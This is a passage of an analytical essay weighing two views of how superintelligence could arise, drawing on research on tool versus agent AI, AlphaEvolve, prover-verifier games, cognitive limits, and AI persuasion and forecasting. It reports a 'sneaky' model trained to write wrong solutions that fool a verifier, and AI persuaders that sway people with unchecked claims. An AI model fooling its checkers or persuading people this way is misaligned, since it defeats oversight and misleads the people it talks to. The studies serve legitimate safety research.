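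An AI that makes decisions only as well as a human expert can still get more done by making them faster. Suppose a screening program takes one minute to run, and a chemist takes 29 minutes to study the results and choose the next search. She completes 16 rounds in an eight-hour day. An AI that makes equally good choices in one minute and works around the clock completes 720 a day, 45 times as many. But if every round also includes a week of laboratory tests, the AI saves less than half an hour per round, and its advantage almost disappears.

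Being software would not automatically connect an AGI to databases and other programs. In older debates on internet forums, some people assumed it would, and others called this a myth. A word processor can't play a video game just because both run on the same computer. Somebody has to build the connection, and until then the AI has to operate other programs much as a person would.

The speed of the connection between an AGI and its tools affects what it can do with them. An engineer could get the same numbers from a pocket calculator or from a postal service that takes a month to reply, but she could design a bridge only with the calculator. Language models already use many other programs, so an AGI descended from them would probably have fast access to its tools from the start.

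Speed also counts towards DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence. Thousands of fast copies of a good chemist with superhuman tools could plausibly meet it in drug design. So the reply works for one interface that thinks at human speed, but not for many fast ones, unless laboratory tests or other slow steps hold them back.

### Why tools tend to become agents

If an AI can make decisions faster than the person operating the tools, there is pressure to remove the person. Gwern argues that this will keep happening. His opponents propose "tool AIs", which only answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. In one of Gwern's examples, an AI predicts which chemical structures will make useful drugs, while doctors run the trials and decide what to give their patients. Gwern thinks that "agent AIs", which take actions themselves, will beat tool AIs.

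The first is economic. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mainly chose between moves their programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

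His second reason is that acting helps a system to learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Similarly, the organisers of a drug trial can often learn as much from fewer patients if they can stop early, or change how they divide patients between treatments as results come in, instead of following a fixed plan. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as one, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

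Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan wants one that makes good use of the available resources, and the AI itself is among the most useful of them. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. This argument applies to a tool that makes broad plans about the world, but not to a protein predictor, which does no planning.

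Both arguments are about agency, which isn't the same as being human-like. A drug-search system that orders its own laboratory tests is an agent, but it doesn't need to be able to hold a conversation. If developers give agency to the core, it would choose its own experiments, so the human-like part could remain only an interface. The fourth premise is doubtful only if developers give agency to the human-like part.

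So far, companies have mostly not limited the human-like part to being an interface. They are training the language models that talk to customers to carry out long tasks and direct other software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users, and points out that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to solve harder problems. It is also practical, because a model that understands instructions and can write code is the easiest kind to put in charge of many different tools.

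### Whether general intelligence comes in parts

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, has a more fundamental objection to the idea of a core and an interface. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that general intelligence is a single faculty that a system either has or lacks. He compares it to Turing-completeness in computers. With enough memory, a Turing-complete machine can run any program that any other computer can run, while a machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't.

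Ruthenis's main example is mathematics. Its fields contain objects that behave in completely different ways, so a system that can invent a new field must be able to form unfamiliar concepts and reason with them. He thinks this ability would apply equally well to people, including to deceiving them. He compares building a brilliant engineer that can't scheme to building a driver that can handle red cars but not blue ones. He attributes similar views to the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, but warns that they may not agree with how he puts it.

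If Ruthenis is right, any core that can do original science and any human-complete interface share a single faculty, which is enough both for doing science and for dealing with people. But he allows that two minds with this faculty can differ greatly in working memory, computing power and skill. So a defender of the module view could accept that the faculty is shared and still expect a very strong core beside a much weaker interface. The interface would then contribute little in practice, just as a keen amateur contributes little to a physics laboratory.

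There are also good reasons to doubt that the faculty is all-or-nothing. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all required some core of general intelligence, but engineers built systems that could do each without it. The same commenter noted that even extremely simple machines can be Turing-complete. If general intelligence is similar, existing AI may have passed the threshold long ago without any sudden jump in ability.

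Ruthenis also thought that a system without the faculty wouldn't contribute novel results. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models that few people would call AGI, has since found many new mathematical constructions. He could fairly reply that improving a construction on request is much easier than inventing a field, but most drug design and engineering is improving things on request. His argument may well hold for the most inventive research but not for a great deal of valuable work.

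### When the general part is the core

AlphaEvolve also reverses the roles in the module view. A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and a scoring program. A language model writes many variations of the starting program, and the scoring program runs and scores each one. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions, has the language model modify them, and repeats the cycle. A run can last days and produce tens of thousands of programs. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, people have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres and design computer circuits as well as to do mathematics.

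*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the two halves as a generator and an evaluator, and says the user typically provides the evaluator. The generator is a general model that learned from human writing, and it produces all the new ideas. The evaluator may be a few lines of code that can only count or measure. So the general part is the core here, and the narrow part checks its output.

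AlphaEvolve's results depend on the scoring program as well as the general language model. Without the scoring program, the model would produce many plausible programs and have no reliable way to pick out the rare one that beats the best known result. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a freely available system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It also gets good results for its cost with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suggests that a good cycle of proposing and checking programs can make up for a weaker model, although the two systems were not run side by side with equal resources.

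Bäuerle and colleagues built an interface for AlphaEvolve too, an assistant that discusses the problem with the user and then writes the description, the starting program and the scoring program. They gave it the tricks that DeepMind's experts had learned, such as the better way to ask about touching spheres. The assistant therefore makes AlphaEvolve easier to use and also improves its results, which an interface that only translated the user's request couldn't do, even if it translated perfectly. Since the assistant is a language model, the interface and the core are the same kind of AI.

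### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An interface can give people access to what the core knows only if people can understand that knowledge. Chess is a good test of this because AlphaZero learned without any human games and plays far better than any person.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans, then discarded those that also appeared in human games and those that another AI couldn't learn from examples. For each remaining pattern, they picked chess positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

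Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of these positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally tried a new set based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Positions in each set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
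| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. All of them improved, though the fourth did so by only one position. Nobody took both tests without the lesson in between, so practice or easier positions in the second set could explain part of the improvement. The scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

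One idea was to improve your own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two out of four after it. Another idea was to gain space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found the right move in one of those positions before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people habitually rank some principles above others, while AlphaZero weighs them afresh in each position.

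The study shows that an interface can convey some superhuman knowledge, at least to experts. No human-like AI took part, and the grandmasters worked out the ideas themselves from examples. But Schut and colleagues had already removed the ideas that seemed hardest to teach, and even after the lesson the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. A patient or a hospital manager would presumably understand much less of the knowledge in a drug-designing core.

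### The price of being easy to check

People may not need to understand how the core reached an answer if they can check that it is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI using grade-school maths problems. When they trained a language model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those from less trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

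Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They wanted the system to be complete, meaning that the large model's honest solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. They rewarded the large model for convincing and correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and for convincing but wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. They trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, and over several rounds it became harder to fool.

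People also found the helpful solutions easier to judge, although only the small model had judged them during training. But the large model improved only half as much as it would have if trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60% accuracy instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

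If this tax applied to every core, the module view would be hard to defend, because people could have superhuman answers or checkable ones but not both. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this, and their design is almost exactly a core and an interface. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it and trained a translator to turn its work into a form a small verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for being convincing when the solver was right and penalised it for doing so when the solver was wrong.

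The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right by itself and 56.9% after translation. A single model that had to be both correct and checkable got only 22.3%. Translation therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy, which is some of the best evidence that an interface can make the core more accessible without changing what it can do. Kim and Lee note that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

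A more important limitation for the module view is that Kim and Lee trained the solver and the translator from the same language model, so the translator started out as capable as the solver. Their experiment doesn't show that a weak interface could explain a much stronger core. Kirchner and colleagues found signs of a limit on how much weaker the verifier can be. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak to follow the argument, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. All of this work used grade-school maths problems whose answers the researchers already knew.

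### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems. The program that checks a Lean proof, such as one of AlphaProof's, is fairly simple. It uses no information about people, and persuasive writing can't affect its result. It works just as well on a proof that no human could have found, because checking a step is much easier than thinking of it. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 work.

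A proof checker is therefore an interface to superhuman results that needs no human-like mind. But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless to them. The checker also establishes only that a result is true. Mathematicians usually want to know why it is true as well, and Bäuerle and colleagues observe that automated systems often produce constructions that give little insight into that.

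A drug can't be proved safe, but it can be tested in a clinical trial, whether or not anybody understands how it works. Doctors used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works. A hospital could likewise benefit from the core's gout drug without following the core's reasoning, but a trial takes years, is expensive and can miss rare side effects.

### When the fourth premise holds

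The human-like part remains only an interface if four conditions hold:

1. The core or the users supply the scientific judgement, including how to split up the problem and when to distrust a good score.
2. The interface doesn't make the system much faster than skilled human operators would, perhaps because laboratory tests or other slow steps set the pace.
3. People can check or use the core's answers without the interface having to redo the science.
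4. The interface doesn't improve the core or build a replacement for it.

A satnav and a chess coach that combines Stockfish with Maia both meet all four conditions. The drug-designing system meets the first only if its core is a general scientist or if human scientists stay closely involved. It probably meets the second for now, because trials are slow.

The fourth condition is the hardest for human-complete AI to meet, because it could do the work of the engineers who built the core. It would remain only an interface if its owners never assigned it that work, but they would have a strong commercial reason to assign it.

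## The ceiling of human cognition and what each view assumes about it

People who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about how much room there is above humans. Three different limits get confused in these arguments:

- The understanding ceiling is the limit of what people could ever understand, even with unlimited time and paper.
- The practical ceiling is the limit of what people can achieve with the time, memory and tools they have.
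- The task ceiling is the limit of how well any mind, human or not, could do a particular task.

Long multiplication shows how large the gap can be between understanding a method and being able to carry it out. A child who has learned the method understands how to multiply two million-digit numbers, but doing it by hand would take tens of thousands of years. A computer finishes almost at once, and no mind could improve on its answer, because that answer is already correct.

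### Whether there are things people can't understand

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares this to systems for writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits and place value are enough to write every whole number. A later system might be more compact, but it couldn't write any additional whole numbers. Deutsch thinks human thought became universal in a similar way when people became able to invent and criticise explanations. In his view, an alien or an AI might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and patience.

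Computer science gives this some support. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program one step at a time, so she is Turing-complete. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains why no future machine is likely to compute anything she could not. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a simple idealised computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. A physical version of the thesis extends this to anything a physical process could calculate, even one that involved throwing particles into a black hole. Nobody can prove either version, but physicists know of no exception. If the physical version is true, a person with enough time and paper could calculate anything a superintelligence could, for example by running the superintelligence's program by hand.

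But the clerk could carry out every step of Stockfish's search without realising that the numbers had anything to do with chess. Turing-completeness therefore shows only that people could reproduce a machine's answers, not that they could understand them. Deutsch replies that if an idea were beyond us for any reason other than speed or memory, part of the world would have no explanation, and he considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural. This doesn't seem to follow, because an explanation might make sense to some other mind without making sense to us.

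It's also hard to say who has made the jump to universality. Very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness can't be what separates people from chimpanzees. Some people never learn algebra despite years of lessons, and most could not have invented quantum mechanics however long they lived. Deutsch can attribute this to differences in knowledge and interest. Alternatively, universality may belong more to communities that pass on what they learn than to their individual members.

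The philosopher Colin McGinn defends nearly the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a fact if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that fact. Monkeys are closed to facts about electrons, and more time wouldn't help them. McGinn thinks humans are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We learn about consciousness through introspection, which gives us no information about neurons, and about brains through the senses, which show us only objects in space. He doubts that either could reveal what connects the two, although he thinks the connection is entirely natural.

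The evidence for closure is thin. We would expect a few centuries without an answer whether the problem was closed to us or just very hard. People can also ask how brains produce consciousness, while a monkey can't ask what an electron is. McGinn could fairly reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. We may not be able to settle this by observation, because a fact that was closed to us would look like something we could use or predict but not explain, and later generations have explained many things like that.

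Stephen Wolfram's position is somewhere in between. The only way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. But any such system also contains regularities that let someone skip steps, as astronomers do when they calculate an eclipse without simulating every day before it. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) suggests that concepts capture these regularities and that brain size limits how many concepts a brain can handle. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can easily form millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name in any language. Wolfram isn't sure how many of them would be useful outside the network that formed them.

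A bigger brain could presumably also hold more in mind at once than the five to seven items an adult can manage, and build more layers of abstraction before getting lost. We might understand only an occasional word of what it said, but Wolfram thinks it could give us a rough, simplified version of its ideas. He has also watched programmers take months or years to get used to the more abstract parts of his company's programming language and then use them comfortably. They did this through education, without needing bigger brains. He thinks no brain of any size could avoid irreducibility entirely. All this is speculation based on an analogy between brains and neural networks, but it seems more plausible than a sharp line between what people can and can't understand.

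### Why universality says little about cost

Suppose someone really did run an AI by hand. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one operation per second, without sleep, one token would take

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds}}{31{,}600{,}000\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 6{,}300\ \text{years}$$

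The clerk would take 63,000 years to produce a sentence of ten tokens. In principle the clerk and the computer can do exactly the same things, but only the computer is fast enough to hold a conversation.

Two minds can have the same range and still be extremely unequal, like the person and the laptop that both count as general in Hassabis's sense. Fox adds that an intelligent machine may greatly reduce the resources a calculation needs even if it can't extend the range of what is calculable, as quantum computers could for factoring large numbers. An argument about what people can understand can safely assume unlimited time, but a company is still at a disadvantage if its competitor finishes the same work in an afternoon.

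Writing facts down doesn't fully make up for a small memory either, because somebody still has to think of two facts together to notice a connection. Wolfram suggests that bigger brains could draw "grand analogies" between distant fields, such as applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. There are about 50 million ways to pair up 10,000 facts. Someone who checked one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need just over 400 years to check them all. Checking every group of three would take about 1.4 million years. Researchers instead use their judgement to pick promising combinations, and nobody knows how many good ideas they miss.

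### Whether evolution left humans near the bottom

Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. We were the first to do it, and there is no reason to expect the first species clever enough to be as clever as a species can be. Our ancestors with less capable brains didn't build cities, and human brains have changed little since the first cities because a few thousand years is a very short time in evolution. Humans may therefore be only just above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

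Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and are organised in much the same way, yet only humans have built power stations. He infers that fairly modest improvements to a brain can make an enormous difference to its abilities.

The timing of civilisation is a problem for Bostrom's argument. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. People seem to have been intelligent enough for civilisation for most of that time, but they may have lacked a stable climate, larger populations or enough accumulated know-how. If so, human intelligence could be well above the minimum that civilisation requires. Yudkowsky's comparison has a similar weakness, because much of what separates a modern person from a chimpanzee, such as the ability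 to build a power station, depends on knowledge that other people worked out and passed on.

A more modest argument doesn't depend on the timing. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and is made of cells that take milliseconds to respond. None of these limits applies to a data centre, which supports Chalmers's view that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also think it unlikely that AI would plateau near human intelligence, at least when many AIs work together. This is a good reason to expect some room for intelligence above the human level, but it doesn't show how much room there is or how useful the extra intelligence would be.

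Some human limits may be helpful. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to think in compact concepts because they take in and give out information much more slowly than their brains process it. To tell a friend about your day, you have to decide what matters and guess what she already knows. A machine that could send its whole memory in a second wouldn't need to learn to do this. Training on human writing seems to teach AI many of our concepts anyway, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

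### How far tools have already raised human reach

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to comparisons that consider the brain alone. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, they are already "superintelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from knowledge and tools, and that people will keep adding to both.

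Quadcopters, the small drones with four rotors, are a good example of how a tool can raise the practical ceiling of human cognition. According to Wolfram, people never managed to control them until digital flight controllers could make most of the adjustments, because there were too many for a human brain to make at once. A child can now fly one, although human brains haven't improved since then.

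AI is a tool too, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by definition, since a person with an AI can always copy its answer, so the pair can hardly do worse than the AI alone unless the person slows it down or overrules it when it's right. But this leaves open how much the person adds. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that does equally well with or without help from a large group of people, though they prefer their other definition. Chess programs roughly meet this standard in chess. If AI met it in science, people would still have access to superhuman results, but it would be odd to count them as human achievements.

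The reply about tools is therefore right about the past, when people supplied the ideas and tools supplied strength, storage and arithmetic, but it is much less reassuring when the tools supply ideas.

### How much better any mind could do

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two competent players always draw, so a superintelligence would draw against a careful ten-year-old. It could do slightly better against a careless opponent by opening in a corner, because then only one of the eight replies, the centre, avoids a forced loss. But anyone can learn this in a minute, so a superintelligence could play practically no better than a competent human.

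In weather forecasting, there may be room for improvement, but each bit of it is expensive. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every two days. If a temperature forecast starts out wrong by 0.1 degrees and becomes useless when it is wrong by 10, the error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 13 days. Now suppose a superintelligence has a perfect model of the atmosphere and measurements that are 1,000 times finer. It gains only

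$$2\ \text{days} \times \log_2(1{,}000) \approx 20\ \text{days}$$

Measurements a million times finer would extend the forecast by 40 days. Forecasting 100 days ahead would require measurements about 11 trillion times finer than the original ones. This example is idealised. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors probably grow faster than the large ones, so the gains would be even smaller.

Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any mind. Signals can't travel faster than light, measurements have finite precision, and some experiments can't be simulated, so they have to be run in real time. Some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, and others provably have no general solution. But Genewein and colleagues point out that we can't infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things people care about, such as curing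 ageing.

A low task ceiling may also matter less than it seems, because there is usually more than one way to reach a goal. A farmer who wants to know if it will rain in two months really wants a good harvest. A superintelligence couldn't predict the rain for her, but it might develop a crop that grows well either way.

### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform people as chess does. They argue that most areas don't require superhuman speed and that many have a lot of "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI would not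 meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, illustrates irreducible error. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If each of 300 events has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and scores 0.21. A decent forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.22. The perfect forecaster has almost no advantage, although even a small one can be valuable in betting.

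But a 70% chance may only reflect what people know. Suppose someone reads more widely and works out that 200 of the events have a 95% chance and the other 100 have a 20% chance. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score falls from 0.21 to 0.085, so much of the error that looked irreducible came from ignorance. Nobody can tell how much error is irreducible until forecasters have stopped finding ways to reduce it. The prediction was therefore a reasonable guess, but it did not follow from the role of chance.

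### What happened in persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

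| Human persuaders | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points in the next experiment.

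Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write short messages at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to match the debaters, its lead over the coached ones disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when claims were false.

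The AI seems to have won because it said more in the same amount of time. When it had to be brief, it was about as persuasive as an expert. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since trained people may already be near the limit of what anyone can achieve in fifty words. It may also be that these models aren't very good at being brief, since the researchers told them to keep to the limit but didn't train a model for it. Either way, the result counts against the claim that speed rarely matters.

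This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest, because people give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment came closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Persuading people to give an average of 21 pence more to charity is also very different from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system.

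The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate follow-up after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on donations. An AI that can talk to millions of people repeatedly could perhaps sustain the effect, but nobody tested this.

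### What happened in forecasting

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals led by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, so their lead was, if anything, growing when Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

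The gap then seems to have closed quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its test. In September, a bot became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

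Both results have weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compared new AI systems with superforecasters' results from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in its superforecasters. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world, as the Hindustan Times notes, and the tournament lasts only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years. AI may also be worse at other kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

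*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That goes too far for now. They predicted that AI wouldn't *meaningfully* outperform trained people, especially teams with tools, and matching old superforecaster results isn't the same as outperforming a current team. But it has become much harder to believe that AI will stop improving at its current level.

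There is some evidence that people and AI share a limit. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench questions on which forecasters could see a price from a prediction market. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. This could be because little error is left to remove. But a market price combines what many people know, so it is hard for any single forecaster to beat, and it isn't the limit of what anyone could know.

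As with persuasion, AI's advantage seems to come mostly from doing more work. A forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. But a model can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week, such as reading election results in Amharic or checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and AI has less need to. Greater speed can therefore make forecasts more accurate, because some errors that seemed irreducible came from facts nobody had time to look up.

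### What each view needs to be true

Deutsch's idea that people are universal explainers is compatible with both views. If he is right, an AGI that thinks like a person can already understand anything, and a superintelligence might be the same kind of mind with more speed and memory. This favours the route view, because superintelligence would not require a new kind of thinking. The forecasting and persuasion results fit this quite well, since general language models overtook many people mainly by doing more in the same time.

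A defender of the module view can accept universality and still argue against scaling human-style thought. If every general mind can eventually reach the same answers, only efficiency matters, and human-style thought is a very inefficient way to do some things. Speeding up a grandmaster's conscious reasoning, for example, would be a poor way to build a better chess program. Human-style thought could then be the part least worth scaling, and worth using only to talk to people. This argument is strong where a more efficient method exists, as it does for chess and protein structures. For open-ended problems, such as deciding what to study next, human-style reasoning may be the only method anyone has.

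If McGinn is right, both views have a problem. An AI that learned all its concepts from people might be unable to grasp the same facts as we are, so the route view works only if the AI can form new concepts. The module view assumes that people can use the core's results. They could take a drug without understanding how it works, but no interface could explain a discovery to people who could not form the necessary concepts.

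The persuasion study is harder for the module view to explain than for the route view. Anyone who thinks the human-like part adds no superhuman capability should expect little room above experts in dealing with people. Yet an AI was more persuasive than experts, even if it succeeded by making more claims rather than by charm. A defender of the module view could attribute the extra claims to knowledge and speed, which belong to the core, but in these experiments a single language model supplied both the facts and the conversation.

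| Ceiling | What the route view must assume | What the module view must assume |
|---|---|---|
| What people can understand at all | An AGI isn't permanently closed to the ideas it needs to build better AI | People can understand, check or at least use enough of what the core produces |
| What people can do with limited time, memory and tools | Human-style thought achieves far more with extra speed and memory, and people with tools don't keep pace | Extra resources achieve more in a differently designed core than in human-style thought |
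| How much better any mind could do at a task | There is a lot of room above experts in AI research, and in most other tasks | There is a lot of room in science, design and search, but little in dealing with people |

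## Whether AI trained on human work is held to human level

Today's general AI models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. If all their abilities come from that text, they might stop improving near the level of the people who wrote it. That would be a problem for the route view, because an AGI built this way couldn't simply grow into a superintelligence. It would also give the module view some support, since a machine that absorbs human thought but can't go beyond it seems much like an interface.

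### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe the most serious version of this worry and credit it to one of their coauthors, Alexander Lerchner. Physicists had to extract the concept of force from how carts, cannonballs and planets move, whereas a language model gets the concept ready-made, in words. The model may combine such concepts faster than anyone and remember far more of them, but if there is an "abstraction barrier", it can't form new basic concepts. Lerchner thinks forming them takes an agent with experiences, who can map the physical world onto symbols and back.

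Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that this model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. If they are right, the rapid progress on today's tests may show only that AI is mastering what people already know how to define and check.

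The claim that a model trained on work from before Newton could not reason its way to general relativity is probably right, but the comparison is harsh because nobody alive then could have done it either. It took people more than two centuries, with telescopes, electrical experiments and each other's published mistakes to learn from. A fairer test would be to give the model a laboratory and see whether it could get as far as Newton.

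Lerchner's philosophical argument is also not enough to establish the barrier. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) is about consciousness, and argues that nothing physical computes anything by itself, because an experiencing agent has to decide which physical states count as which symbols. Even if that is true, a program that sorts camera images into groups could still find groups that help predict what happens next, whether or not it experiences anything.

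Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar case using the discovery of general relativity, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports. He accepts that language models can find patterns in data, derive conclusions from assumptions and choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he doubts that they can invent a cause nobody has described. When Einstein began work on the theory, Newton's physics fitted the measurements extremely well. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have proposed a hidden planet too. Einstein started instead by imagining that a person in free fall wouldn't feel gravity,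 and Zahavy thinks this kind of imagination depends on having a body.

But Einstein also had another kind of error to work on, a contradiction between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which Einstein's special relativity had ruled out in 1905. An AI that looked for contradictions between accepted theories could have found this one without new data. Resolving it is much harder, and nobody has shown that a language model could have done so.

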